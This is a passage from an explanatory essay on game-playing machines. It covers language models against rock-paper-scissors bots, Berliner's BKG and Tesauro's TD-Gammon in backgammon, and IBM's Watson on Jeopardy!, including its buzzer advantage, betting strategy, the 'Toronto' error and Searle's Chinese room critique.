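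No person played against a model. Each of the 15 bots follows a pattern that a player could in principle find and exploit completely. The bots keep to their patterns however badly they are losing, while a human opponent might notice and change strategy.

### What the fitted programs suggest

To find out how the players might be choosing, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to write short programs that predict a player's next move from the game so far. They fitted programs separately to the people and to each model, and tested them on games held back from the search. They then picked the simplest program that predicted nearly as well as the best.

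All of the chosen programs contain an opponent model, a running estimate of what the other player will do next, but they differ in how much it records. The programs for people and for GPT OSS count only how often the opponent has played each move, which takes three numbers. The two Gemini programs count how often the opponent plays each move after each possible previous move, which takes nine. GPT-5.1's program uses the opponent's previous two moves, which takes 27. If a bot cycles through rock, paper and scissors in order, the three counts don't help predict its next move because it plays each equally often, but the nine counts soon show that paper follows rock.

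Wang and colleagues' suggested explanation for the higher win rates, larger opponent models, can't be complete, because the medium bots choose each move based on the result of the last round, and none of these opponent models records results. The programs also have a second component, which stores how well each move has worked. For people, Gemini and GPT-5.1 alike, it keeps separate values for every combination of moves in the previous round, which is enough in principle to beat the medium bots.

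The human program learns only from the moves it makes. After losing with rock to paper, it lowers the value of rock. The Gemini and GPT-5.1 programs also take into account that scissors would have won, so they adjust the values of all three moves each round. There are nine possible previous rounds and three moves to try after each, so this should save a lot of time, which fits the finding that people learn to win later. The GPT OSS program also learns from unplayed moves, but it keeps only one value per move regardless of the previous round, which would explain why it fails against the medium bots.

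None of the fitted programs allows for an opponent that is predicting its moves, which is a weakness against the eight adaptive bots. Iocaine Powder is designed to handle such opponents. It swaps the two players' histories to forecast its own next move, then plays the move that would beat the bot's best reply to that forecast.

These programs are hypotheses about behaviour, as Wang and colleagues stress, and a quite different process inside a person or a model could produce the same choices. The programs also leave much of the behaviour unexplained. The one for Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the model's actual choices a typical probability of 0.49, compared with 0.33 for blind guessing. The programs did show that the models are poor stand-ins for people in research of this kind, since the human program predicted the models' choices worse than the models' own programs did, and the models' programs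 were likewise worse than the human program at predicting people's choices.

### Playing randomly when prediction fails

The evidence on whether language models can play randomly against a better predictor is mostly indirect. GPT OSS did worse against the two hardest adaptive bots than a random player would have, so its choices must have contained patterns the bots could use. The three stronger models avoided this, but that doesn't show they were choosing randomly. They may have changed their habits too often for the bots' counts to predict their moves.

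Researchers can also remove all randomness through the way they connect a model to the game. Lanctot's and Hennes's groups always played the move that would beat the model's most likely forecast, so the same history always produced the same move. Anyone with a copy of the model and its instructions could have calculated every move in advance and won all 1,000 rounds, much as Nostradamus did against the random player. The worst losses in their tests were far smaller, at 46 and 67 points a match, but no opponent tried that attack.

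A model that writes a program can play randomly more easily, because the program can call a random-number generator. The programs that Gemini developed with AlphaEvolve lost only 25 points a match to their toughest opponent, though they also won much less than the others. People can use outside help too. When Friedman wrote in 1999 that people make poor randomisers, one reader suggested using a digital watch and another suggested rolling a die. The models in Wang and colleagues' experiment, however, were told to consider the opponent's strategy and reply only with their choice.

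## Backgammon: a lucky win in 1979 and a program that taught itself

On 15 July 1979, with some help from the dice, a computer program called BKG 9.8 beat the world backgammon champion, Luigi Villa of Italy, in Monte Carlo. Villa had won the title a day earlier. The program was written by Hans Berliner, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and a former world champion at correspondence chess. It won the exhibition match 7–1 and took a $5,000 prize. It was the first program to beat a world champion at any board or card game, 18 years before Deep Blue's win at chess.

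Backgammon's two players each move 15 pieces in opposite directions along a track of 24 spaces, called points. A piece alone on a point is a blot, and an opponent who lands on it sends it back to the start. Two or more pieces on a point are safe and block the opponent. The first player to take all 15 pieces off the board wins. If the loser has not taken any off, the win is a "gammon" and counts double. Before rolling, a player may offer to double the stake, and the opponent must accept or concede the game at the current stake.

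### How BKG chose its moves

Two dice can fall in 21 ways, and a player can usually play each roll in about 20 ways. Looking one turn ahead therefore means considering about 400 possibilities, and the number multiplies with every further turn. Berliner (1980) explains in *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion* that this is why BKG did almost no searching. The program listed the legal moves, scored each resulting position, and played the move with the highest score.

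The score was a sum of the form *A*<sub>1</sub>*F*<sub>1</sub> + *A*<sub>2</sub>*F*<sub>2</sub> + … + *A*<sub>n</sub>*F*<sub>n</sub>. Each *F* measured a feature of the position, such as the danger to blots, the strength of a blockade or the lead in the race, and each *A* was the weight given to that feature. In Berliner's first version the *A*s were constants, so they could only reflect a feature's average importance. He then divided positions into classes with a separate formula for each, but the scores jumped at the borders between classes, and the program made bad moves to cross a border or to avoid crossing one. In the version that worked, the *A*s changed gradually with the position, so a blockade could count for less as more of the opponent's pieces got past it.

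This change raised the program's score on a set of textbook problems from 45% to 66% and its share of points against the best commercial backgammon machine from 56% to 78%. Berliner had added only 15–20% more information about the game.

### What the dice did in Monte Carlo

*Computer Backgammon* (Berliner, 1980) describes each of the match's five games. BKG won the first at a doubled stake. In the second, Villa declined BKG's double, although the watching experts thought he should have accepted, and this made the score 3–0. In the third, BKG accepted a double that it should have declined. It was losing until a series of bad rolls forced Villa to expose his pieces, and BKG hit one and won two more points. It conceded the fourth game by declining a double.

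In the fifth game, again at a doubled stake, BKG was well behind in the race. Over the next 12 turns it rolled 31 more steps than Villa. The standard deviation of a single roll is 4.3 steps, so the standard deviation of the difference between two sets of 12 rolls is 4.3 × √24, or about 21. A given player will get ahead by 31 or more only about 7% of the time. Even then, BKG had only a 20% chance of winning until it rolled a double six and took off its last four pieces. If Villa had won that game normally, the score would have been 5–3 and the match would have gone on.

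Berliner later went through the moves and found that BKG had missed the best play in eight of its 73 unforced decisions, though only one of these errors caused it any trouble. Villa had made the technically correct play almost every time. Berliner also gave BKG the 80 unforced decisions that Villa had faced, and it chose Villa's move in 51 of them. Of the other 29 choices, one was clearly better than Villa's, seven were clearly worse, and Berliner did not think he played well enough to judge the remaining 21. He rated the program as an advanced intermediate player and told Villa that Villa was the better player.

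### What a match to seven points can show

Given the odds, BKG's win was not a great surprise. Paul Magriel, a former world champion who had advised Berliner, gave it a 35–40% chance beforehand. The bookmakers' prices, without their profit margin, imply about the same. Berliner thought a good intermediate player would beat a world-class one in about a third of seven-point matches.

A simple calculation gives similar figures. It assumes that the weaker player has the same chance *p* in every game, that the games are independent, and that each game is worth the same number of points. If each is worth one point, the weaker player has to win at least seven games out of a possible 13, which has a probability of

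Σ<sub>k=7…13</sub> C(13, *k*) *p*<sup>k</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>13−k</sup>,

where C(13, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* games out of 13. If every game is worth two points, four wins out of seven are enough.

| Weaker player's chance in each game | Match to 7, one-point games | Match to 7, two-point games | Match to 25, one-point games | Match to 25, two-point games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 36% | 39% | 24% | 31% |
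| 40% | 23% | 29% | 8% | 15% |

Stakes vary within a real match, and the calculation leaves out skill at doubling. But Berliner describes a long-run edge of 60% as "quite extreme", so the two rows probably cover most gaps between serious players. A program exactly as good as Villa would have won half of such matches, and one with a 45% chance in each game would have won 36–39%. The equal program was therefore only about 1.3 or 1.4 times as likely to win as the weaker one, so BKG's victory is weak evidence that it was as good as Villa.

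Villa's own title had depended on the length of the match. In *1979 Monte Carlo World Championship*, Robertie (1980) reports that Villa trailed Jeff Westheimer 5–15 after 12 games of the 25-point final. Westheimer would have won the title if the final had been played to seven points.

### A program that learned from its own games

Berliner had put human knowledge of backgammon into BKG by hand. Gerald Tesauro of IBM tried having a program learn by self-play, or playing against copies of itself. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes the result.

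TD-Gammon is a neural network, a large formula with thousands of adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes a numerical description of the board and computes weighted sums, first in a layer of "hidden units" and then in the outputs. The outputs estimate how likely each side is to win normally or with a gammon. The program uses these estimates to calculate the position's expected value in points, which backgammon players call its equity.

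Training begins with random weights. The program plays both sides. For each roll of the dice, the network scores every legal move and the program plays the best-scoring one. After each move, it adjusts the weights so that its estimate for the earlier position moves a little towards its estimate for the new one. The later estimate is usually better because it takes account of one more roll and is closer to the end of the game. When the game finishes, the actual result takes the place of the next estimate. Over many games, information about who won spreads back from the final positions to earlier ones.

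This method is temporal-difference learning. With *Y*<sub>t</sub> for the estimate at step *t* and *w*<sub>t</sub> for the weights, the update rule is

*w*<sub>t+1</sub> − *w*<sub>t</sub> = α (*Y*<sub>t+1</sub> − *Y*<sub>t</sub>) Σ<sub>k=1…t</sub> λ<sup>t−k</sup> ∇<sub>w</sub>*Y*<sub>k</sub>.

Here α sets the size of the weight changes, and ∇<sub>w</sub>*Y*<sub>k</sub>, the gradient, is how much the estimate at step *k* would change if a weight rose slightly. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far the correction reaches back to earlier positions.

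Suppose the program estimates White's chance of winning at 50% in the second position of a game and 60% after the next move, a difference of 0.1. If α is 0.1 and λ is 0.5, then for a weight whose gradient is 0.4 at the first position and 0.2 at the second, the sum is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, and the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.004. If λ were 0, only the second position would count and the weight would rise by 0.002. The program corrects every other weight in the same way.

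The network's first games were terrible and could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal play. Within a few thousand games it had learned to hit blots, protect its own pieces and build safe points. Tesauro reports that the first version, which received only the positions of the pieces, trained for 200,000 games. *Applications and Case Studies*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the figure as 300,000. After this training, the program played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games.

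The versions that played experts had some human help. Tesauro gave them the hand-designed features from Neurogammon and, after training, added an existing formula to handle doubling. From version 2.0, the program also looked ahead to the opponent's possible replies.

| Version | Training games | Opponents | Result in points | Average per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 300,000 | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel and Malcolm Davis | −13 in 51 games | −0.25 |
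| 2.0 | 800,000 | Various leading players | −7 in 38 games | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | 1,500,000 | Bill Robertie | −1 in 40 games | −0.03 |
| 3.0 | 1,500,000 | Neil Kazaross | +6 in 20 games | +0.30 |

The averages rise steadily, but the samples are small. If the result of one game typically differs from the average by two points, the standard error is about 0.3 points a game after 40 games and 0.45 after 20. All four results would then be within one standard error of zero, and the scores alone could not show that any version was better or worse than its opponents.

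The experts' opinions of its moves were more informative. Robertie, a former world champion, estimated that version 1.0 would lose 0.2 to 0.25 points a game to a world-class player, and that BKG would have lost 0.3 to 0.4. He thought version 2.1 was within a few hundredths of a point of the best humans. Kit Woolsey, another leading player, thought it judged complicated positions far better than he did, though people could still beat it in some simpler ones by calculating carefully.

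### Separating luck from skill

Analysts can learn much more from a game by judging every decision in it. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (2025), which Tesauro and Gregory Galperin first presented in 1996, describes the main tool, the rollout. A computer plays a position to the end many times with different dice rolls and averages the results to estimate the position's equity. To check a move, an analyst rolls out each alternative. The player's error is the difference between the best move's equity and the chosen move's equity, regardless of later rolls in the game.

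The same estimates can measure luck. *Luck analysis*, a section of the manual for the free program GNU Backgammon, compares the equity after a roll with the average over all possible rolls, and labels a gain of more than 0.6 points "very lucky". Suppose a player's average equity before rolling is 0.1, the roll allows a move worth 0.8, and the player chooses one worth 0.72. The player had 0.7 points of luck and made an error of 0.08. Subtracting the net luck from the final score leaves a much less noisy measure of skill, and poker researchers use a similar correction. By this accounting, BKG's last double six raised its chance of winning the game by 80 percentage points through luck alone.

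In 1998, TD-Gammon lost a 100-game exhibition to Malcolm Davis by eight points through bad luck. By rollout estimates, its errors in moving pieces averaged 0.05 points a game and Davis's averaged 0.183, a difference of about 13 points over the match in the program's favour. But it lost 32 points in a single game that it had doubled and then lost with a gammon. *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002), a paper by Tesauro, concludes that with shallow lookahead the program surpassed the best human players.

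The weak point of this method is that a backgammon program also does the judging. GNU Backgammon's *Overall rating* warns that its error totals favour whichever program does the analysis. If its weakest setting analyses a game it played against a stronger setting, the weakest setting comes out as the favourite. Rollouts are less vulnerable because they count how games end, and mistakes in the play tend to affect similar positions alike. Tesauro explains TD-Gammon's good moves in the same way. Its equity estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, but by about the same amount for every move under consideration, so it still ranked the moves correctly.

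Human players trusted the rollouts enough to change their openings. For about 30 years, experts who opened with a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had used the 1 to move a piece from their 6 point to their 5 point. This "slot" risks a hit for the chance to build a strong position quickly. In 1992 Robertie published TD-Gammon's analysis, which favoured "splitting" the two rearmost pieces by moving one from the 24 point to the 23 point. A few top players tried the split and did well in tournaments, which was useful evidence because it did not depend on TD-Gammon's own evaluations. By 1995 the slot had almost disappeared.

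### Why self-play worked so well in backgammon

A program that learns only by playing itself can get stuck playing the same few kinds of game. It may then settle on a poor strategy that works against its own style of play, as earlier researchers had found in checkers and Go. Tesauro suggests that the dice help prevent this by forcing the program into positions it would not have chosen. They also ensure that even random play eventually produces a winner, so every game gives the program a result to learn from. Because a small change in a backgammon position usually makes only a small change in the chance of winning, the network has a smoother pattern to learn than it would in chess.

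Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, used a much cruder method to test how much of the success was due to backgammon itself. They made small random changes to a copy of a network's weights and had the copy play the original a few times. If the copy won enough games, they moved the original's weights 5% of the way towards the copy's. After 100,000 rounds, the network won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences.

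Pollack and Blair attribute much of this success to how often backgammon games turn around. While the two sides' pieces could still hit each other, their network's chance of winning mostly stayed between 15% and 85%. An early mistake therefore rarely decided the game, and the network could still learn from the consequences of later moves. In Monopoly, by contrast, an early lead tends to grow.

Tesauro replied in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (1998) by testing one of his 1992 networks against Pubeval. The network had the same number of hidden units as Pollack and Blair's and won nearly 56% of its games, while their best reached 45%. He calculated that the gap equaled 400 to 550 rating points, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one. He suspected that the cruder method had learned only the average value of each feature,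 the same limitation Berliner had found in his first version of BKG. Backgammon seems easy enough to learn from self-play that even a crude method makes progress, but temporal-difference learning got much further.

Tesauro expected games without dice to be harder for this approach. He thought a program learning such a game would need another source of variety, such as random starting positions or some randomness in its choice of moves.

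## Watson on Jeopardy!

Unlike a backgammon program, which starts from an exact description of the board, IBM's quiz machine Watson had to interpret a clue written in allusive, often joking English, find an answer, and decide within seconds whether to risk money on it. In February 2011 it beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, arguably the show's two best human players, over two televised games, finishing with $77,147 to Jennings's $24,000 and Rutter's $21,600. Markoff (2011), in *Computer Wins on 'Jeopardy!'*, reported that Jennings, who had once won 74 games in a row, conceded by writing on his screen, "I, for one, welcome our new computer overlords."

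### Rules of the contest

A game has two boards, each with six categories of five clues. Clues further down a column are worth more money, and the values double on the second board. Clues are statements, and contestants phrase their answers as questions. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010), IBM's main account of the system, gives the example "Chile shares its longest land border with this country." The correct response is "What is Argentina?"

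A correct response adds the clue's value to the contestant's score and lets them choose the next square. A wrong one subtracts the value and lets the other two contestants try. Nobody may buzz until the host has finished reading the clue and a light comes on. Anyone who buzzes too early must wait half a second to buzz again, according to Ferrucci and colleagues, though Markoff puts the wait at about a quarter of a second.

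The first board has one hidden Daily Double and the second has two. A contestant who finds one can bet from $5 up to their whole score, or up to the top value on the board if that is larger. Contestants write down their bets on the final clue after seeing only its category. They then see the clue and have 30 seconds to answer.

IBM and the producers agreed to leave out clues that depended on pictures or sound, and categories that the host would have to explain. Gondek (2010), in *How Watson “sees,” “hears,” and “speaks” to play Jeopardy!*, notes that the show also omits picture and sound clues when a contestant can't see or hear them.

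### From clue to answer

IBM's researchers analysed nearly 2,000 past games to find out how good Watson had to be. The typical winner got to answer 40–50% of the clues and was right on 85–95% of them. During his winning streak, Jennings answered 62% of the clues, 92% of them correctly. After four weeks of adaptation, IBM's existing question-answering system got 13% of a sample of clues right. Even on the 5% of clues where it was most confident, it was right less than half the time.

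A team of about 20 people spent three years building a replacement called DeepQA. It worked from a stored collection of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works, with no internet access during play. It processed each clue in several stages.

Watson first analysed the wording of each clue, looking especially for a word that named the kind of answer required. For example, the answer to a chess clue about "this maneuver" had to be a maneuver, in this case castling. A sample of 20,000 clues contained about 2,500 different words of this kind, and about 12% of the clues had none. Because of this variety, Watson could look up the answer directly in a database for fewer than 2% of clues.

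Watson ran many text searches at once and collected several hundred candidate answers. The right answer was among the top 250 candidates about 85% of the time. Later stages could not recover an answer that the searches had missed. A quick filter then cut the list to about 100.

For each remaining candidate, Watson searched again for passages that contained both the candidate and the words of the clue. More than 50 scoring programs then rated this evidence. For the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", Watson found the passage "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." A scorer that counted shared words rated Ford and Nixon about equally. Another compared the grammar of the two sentences and gave a higher score to Nixon, who received the pardon. On the Chile clue, simple search ranked Bolivia higher because newspapers often mention its border dispute with Chile, but the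 geographical scorers and the more reliable sources supported Argentina. On a clue about a man who was a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, a scorer that compared dates ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817, and left Cervantes.

Finally, the system merged different names for the same answer, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe". A formula trained on old clues with known answers combined all the scores into a ranking and a confidence figure, the estimated probability that the top answer was right.

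Watson took two hours to answer a clue on a single processor, but three to five seconds on about 2,500 processor cores. On the 70% of clues where it was most confident, it was right about 85% of the time by 2010, up from 70% at the end of 2008.

Watson's method could be used beyond *Jeopardy!*, but it needed retuning for other work. In 2008 Ferrucci and colleagues tried it on the more plainly worded questions of the Text Retrieval Conference, a research competition. It answered about 35% correctly, compared with more than 50% of *Jeopardy!* clues at the time. After the team spent a few weeks adding components and retraining the final ranking, it answered more than 60% of the conference questions correctly.

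### When to buzz

A wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, so a contestant needs to know which answers to trust. Suppose two systems each know the answers to 40% of the clues, and each attempts only the half where it is most confident. The one with perfect confidence estimates will get 80% of its attempts right, while the one with meaningless estimates will get 40%.

Watson normally buzzed if its confidence was above about 50%. With confidence *c* on a clue worth *D* dollars, the expected change in score from answering is

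*cD* − (1 − *c*)*D* = (2*c* − 1)*D*,

which is positive when *c* is above one half. Tesauro and colleagues found that the best threshold early in a game is actually a little lower, because a contestant who stays silent usually leaves the money to an opponent. Let *G* be how much a right answer raises the chance of winning the game, and let *N* be the change from staying silent, which is negative. A wrong answer costs about *G* and still leaves the clue to the opponents, so buzzing is worthwhile if

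*cG* + (1 − *c*)(*N* − *G*) ≥ *N*, or *c* ≥ *G* / (2*G* − *N*).

For a $1,000 clue early in a game between average human contestants, *G* is about 3.25 percentage points and *N* about −0.96, which gives a threshold of 43.6%. IBM kept Watson's threshold at 50% because the system was slightly overconfident in that range and its wrong answers often revealed the right one. Many of Watson's human opponents thought even 50% was too low.

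Near the end of a game the threshold could move much further. In one practice game Watson had $28,000, its opponents had $13,500 and $12,800, and the last clue before the final was worth $800. The best threshold was zero, because a wrong guess would do Watson no more harm than silence. A right answer would put Watson out of reach. If it answered wrongly or stayed silent, the second-placed player would still have to get this clue right to have a chance of overtaking it.

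### How Watson set its bets

When Watson found a Daily Double, it compared the possible bets using the formula

*E*(bet) = *p* × *V*(*S* + bet) + (1 − *p*) × *V*(*S* − bet).

Here *p* is the estimated chance of answering correctly, *S* is Watson's score, and *V* is the estimated chance of winning the game with the score that results from the bet, given the opponents' scores and the remaining clues. *E* is therefore Watson's overall chance of winning if it makes that bet.

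Watson estimated *p* from thousands of old categories and from how many clues it had already got right and wrong in the current one. *V* came from a neural network that learned by reinforcement learning over millions of simulated games, much as TD-Gammon had. The simulated opponents had the habits of real contestants from about 3,000 episodes, including how often they buzzed, how often they were right and how they bet. The simulator decided at random, with realistic probabilities, who buzzed and who was right, without using any clues.

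In one practice game, Watson had $11,000 and its two opponents had $4,200 each. Watson had answered four clues correctly in a category when it found a Daily Double behind the fifth. That record gave it a confidence of 75%, the highest the model allowed, and the bet with the highest *E* was about $9,300. At a confidence of 45%, that bet would have been the $5 minimum, and at 85% it would have been the whole $11,000.

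At 75% confidence, Watson was three times as likely to be right as wrong, so it made sense to risk most of a comfortable lead. Raising the bet is worthwhile as long as the resulting gain in the chance of winning the game after a right answer is more than a third of the loss after a wrong one. In this position, that was true for bets up to about $9,300.

Watson actually bet $6,700 and answered correctly. Its designers had added a penalty for bets whose two outcomes were far apart and a limit on how much a wrong answer could hurt. The smaller bet lowered Watson's overall chance of winning from 76.6% to 76.4%, but raised its chance of winning after a wrong answer by more than 10 percentage points. The designers accepted this tradeoff because the estimates of *p* and *V* could be wrong.

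On the last Daily Double, human contestants bet $2,870 on average, while the simulations recommended $6,220. One contestant with $10,400, against opponents with $11,400 and $9,400, bet only $1,000. Tesauro and colleagues estimate that this player had a 70% chance of answering correctly, and that the $1,000 bet would leave a 39% chance of winning the game after a right answer and 31% after a wrong one, or 0.7 × 39% + 0.3 × 31% = 36.6% overall. Betting everything would have made those chances 70% after a right answer and 3% after a wrong one, or 49.9% overall. The contestant got the clue right and won anyway. On average, people lost between 2.9 and 4.0 percentage points of winning chance when betting on the last Daily Double, while Watson lost about 0.25 on its Daily Doubles.

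For the final clue of an ordinary game, Watson's bet was a best response to past contestants' bets. Its designers considered a Nash equilibrium but thought it far-fetched to expect average contestants to play one. They accepted that someone who watched many of Watson's final bets might learn to exploit them, but the risk was small because opponents in practice saw only a few games.

Watson also hunted for Daily Doubles, which are most common in the lower rows and in the first column. After each square, it updated the odds that each remaining square hid one. In simulated matches against top champions, it won 62% of the time when it took the squares in order and 71% when it hunted for Daily Doubles.

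The simulated Watson won 50% of the time when it used simple rules of thumb for all of these decisions and 70% when it used the full strategies. Its knowledge and buzzer speed were the same in both cases.

### Practice games and the televised match

These simulations matched real games closely. Before 55 practice games against strong players, the simulator predicted that Watson would win 72% of them, and Watson won 71%.

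IBM held the practice games in a replica of the television studio. The show supplied episodes taped but not yet broadcast, so nobody could have seen the clues. In the first series, from October 2009 to March 2010, Watson won 47 of 73 games, or 64%, mostly against people who had appeared on the show once or twice. In autumn 2010 an improved version won 39 of 55, or 71%, against finalists and semi-finalists from the annual Tournament of Champions. The standard error is about six percentage points in both series. Three equally good players would each win a third of their games, so luck can't explain either record.

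Watson could still lose. It failed to win 16 games of the second series, and one contestant, Greg Lindsay, beat it three times.

The televised match is weaker evidence. IBM estimated from simulations that Watson had about a 71% chance of beating two of the show's top ten players over two games. A machine exactly as good as those players would have won a third of the time, so a Watson as strong as IBM believed was only about twice as likely to win. The wide margin is some evidence of Watson's strength, but large bets can make margins wide. IBM's researchers acknowledged to Markoff that if Jennings had won one more important Daily Double in the second game, the match might have come down to the final clue.

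### The buzzer

Watson received each clue as text the moment it appeared on the board. When the light came on, Watson received a signal, and a mechanical thumb pressed the same kind of button the other contestants held. When its confidence was high, it could press within 10 milliseconds.

For the simulator, IBM estimated how often Watson would be first when all three contestants tried to buzz. It estimated about 80% against average contestants, 73% against champions and 70% against the ten best players in its records. Even 70% is more than twice the one-third share that equal players would each get, and it would leave each opponent with about 15%.

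Jennings thought Watson's advantage on the buzzer was decisive. TIME's *10 Questions for IBM's Watson* quotes him as saying that Watson could buzz with the same precision every time and that "Human reflexes can't compete with computer circuits in this regard." In a Slate article that Moseman quotes in *"What Is Champion?" IBM's Watson Seals Its Jeopardy Victory*, he added that the player with the fastest thumb usually wins, even in games between people. Keany, another former champion, recalls in *Jeopardy Champion* that on her second show she knew about 40% more answers than she was able to give, because one opponent was better on the buzzer.

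IBM replied that people have an advantage of their own. Gondek explains that the best contestants don't wait for the light. They listen to the host and time their press for the end of the last word, while Watson could only react to the signal, so people sometimes got in first. Rutter told Markoff, "I beat Watson a couple of times", and both men said that Watson's speed was not necessarily unfair.

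The reply is accurate but doesn't help IBM much. To beat a 10-millisecond reaction, a person has to press in the first hundredth of a second after the light comes on. Pressing sooner brings a penalty at least 25 times as long as that window. Good players can occasionally hit that window, but IBM's own 70% estimate already includes their successes.

A rough calculation suggests that speed and betting account for much of Watson's winning margin. IBM estimated that the ten best human players wanted to answer 85.5% of clues and were right on 91.5% of those, so they would have answered about 78% of all clues correctly. *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (Noever and McKee, 2026) cites an analysis in which Watson had the right answer to 75.4% of the clues in the televised contest. The comparison probably favors Watson, because only its figure includes low-confidence guesses. Watson thus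 seems to have known about as much as a top champion, which was remarkable for a machine in 2011 but doesn't explain a score three times as high.

### Why Watson answered "Toronto"

Watson's best-known mistake came on the final clue of the first game, in the category U.S. cities. The clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a World War II battle. Watson answered, "What is Toronto?????" Jennings and Rutter both answered correctly with Chicago, which has O'Hare and Midway.

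A person would take the category as a strict requirement, but Watson had learned from old games that categories are unreliable. David Ferrucci, who led the project, told Markoff that answers in categories such as "U.S. cities" had included countries, European cities and mayors. Ferrucci also said that Watson would have given the words "U.S. city" more weight if they had appeared in the clue itself (Rashid, 2011, *IBM’s Watson Wins in ‘Jeopardy,’ Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography*). The clue referred to the city only as "its", so it was among the minority of clues that don't name the kind of answer required.

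Other evidence was misleading or weak. Several American towns are named Toronto, and the Canadian city has an American League baseball team. The New Atlantis (2011) pointed out that no words in the clue or the category were strongly associated with Chicago, so a text search would find little evidence for it.

Watson's confidence in Toronto was 14%, and Chicago came second with 11%. Watson would not have buzzed in on an ordinary clue with confidence that low, but every contestant must answer the final one. Its designers used the five question marks to show viewers that its confidence was low.

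The mistake cost Watson $947, less than 3% of its score. Before the clue, it had $36,681, against $5,400 for Rutter and $2,400 for Jennings, according to IEEE Spectrum. It ended the game more than $25,000 ahead. If it had bet everything, it would have started the second game behind both opponents.

Contestants bet before they see the clue, so Watson set its small bet, which Ferrucci praised, from the scores and the category title alone. Rashid's report therefore can't be quite right in explaining the bet by saying that Watson, with a confidence of about 30%, "knew it didn't know the answer". In *Watson’s wagering strategies*, Tesauro describes a separate model that predicted Watson's accuracy from the title, using its results on thousands of past categories. Watson did unusually badly in some categories, including U.S. cities. The 30% may have been this model's estimate before the clue, and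 the 14% Watson's later confidence in its answer, which would explain why the published figures differ.

Watson's betting program used the category title, "U.S. Cities", to predict that Watson would probably be wrong, and it made a good bet as a result. The answering program gave the title too little weight to exclude a city in Canada, so Watson answered incorrectly.

### Stakes as numbers

Watson calculated its bets better than any person could during a game. The network that estimated its chance of winning used the scores, the number and value of the remaining clues, and the number of Daily Doubles left. Watson had no information about why the result mattered, such as what a million dollars can buy or how a loss would affect IBM's image.

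People set the objective for Watson's bets. In practice games, the program maximised its chance of finishing first. For the televised match, IBM's team debated the value of second place and settled on half that of first. For most of the practice games, Tesauro and colleagues also overruled the program when it recommended a certain kind of small final bet, partly because losing after such a bet would be embarrassing. The program could account for embarrassment only after someone had turned it into a rule or a number. The same methods would have calculated bets just as carefully for a different objective, even a foolish one.

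### Did Watson know that it had won?

The philosopher John Searle made a broader claim in the *Wall Street Journal*, under the headline "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'". The blog post *Just FYI* quotes his argument, a version of his Chinese room thought experiment. Searle imagines being locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and an English rule book for handling them. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to pass back answers as good as a native speaker's, although he understands no Chinese.

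Searle argues that a computer running a program has only what he has in the Chinese room, which is symbols and rules for manipulating them, and "Symbols are not meanings." If following the rules doesn't make him understand Chinese, running a program can't make a computer understand anything. He concludes that Watson didn't understand the questions, its own answers, or the fact that it had won.

The usual objection to Searle is that the whole system of man, rule book and symbols might understand Chinese, even though the man doesn't. The man corresponds to the computer's processor, and nobody claims that the processor understands. Searle usually answers that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics reply that the memorised system could understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Each side relies on an intuition that the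 other disputes.

In an excerpt from his Slate article in Newsday's *Ken Jennings on Watson, IBM*, Jennings says that Watson's techniques for unravelling clues "sounded just like mine": pick out the key words, search memory for associations, and check the results against the category and the kind of answer required. Hot Air's *What it's like to get whipped by a computer on Jeopardy* (2011) quotes him as saying that his brain seemed to be doing more or less the same thing when he decided to buzz. If so, describing Watson's procedure as mere searching and scoring doesn't by itself show that Watson lacked understanding, since a similar description fits a person who does understand. But Jennings was comparing IBM's briefing with his impressions of his own thinking, and people often can't observe how they think. The similarity also doesn't show that Watson had whatever else makes Jennings's thinking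 meaningful to him.

Other critics relied on Watson's mistakes. In MIT Technology Review's *The Brains Behind Watson* (2011), the MIT researcher Boris Katz says that blunders such as its Toronto response show that Watson was incapable of anything like human cognition. Better performance could weaken this argument, whereas Searle's would apply just as well to a machine that never made a mistake. Some mistakes are also stronger evidence of misunderstanding than others. IEEE Spectrum describes a clue that asked for a period of art. Watson responded with an artist, which suggests that it had misunderstood the question, while the human players understood that they had to name a period but named the wrong one.

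Whether Watson knew it had won depends partly on what counts as knowing. Watson tracked whether it could still lose. When it had a large enough lead, one of its rules stopped it from buzzing if a wrong answer could put a certain win at risk. On the last five clues before the end of the televised match, its buzzing program calculated no difference between its options, because Watson was certain to win either way. This is knowledge in the limited sense that a thermostat has information about a room. Watson could use this information only for buzzing and betting. It had no program for discussing the match, comparing it with earlier ones or explaining why people cared about it.

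Searle's conclusion is therefore right in the everyday sense, but Watson's design supports it better than his Chinese room argument does. That argument applies to every digital computer, so it can't distinguish Watson from a machine that could talk sensibly about its victory, and that difference is important to anyone interested in what machines can do.

### Language models on Jeopardy! clues

General language models now answer the clues better than Watson did, though they were not built for the show. Noever and McKee tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on a random sample of 300 clues. They also tested a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, on all 529,939 clues in a public collection covering 1984 to 2025. The smaller model is a 9-gigabyte file that runs on a single graphics processor.

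| System and clues | Number of clues | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Watson, all clues in the televised contest | – | 75.4% |
| Watson, only the clues it was confident enough to attempt | – | 94.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, whole collection | 529,939 | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, clues broadcast after its training | 8,950 | 65.0% |
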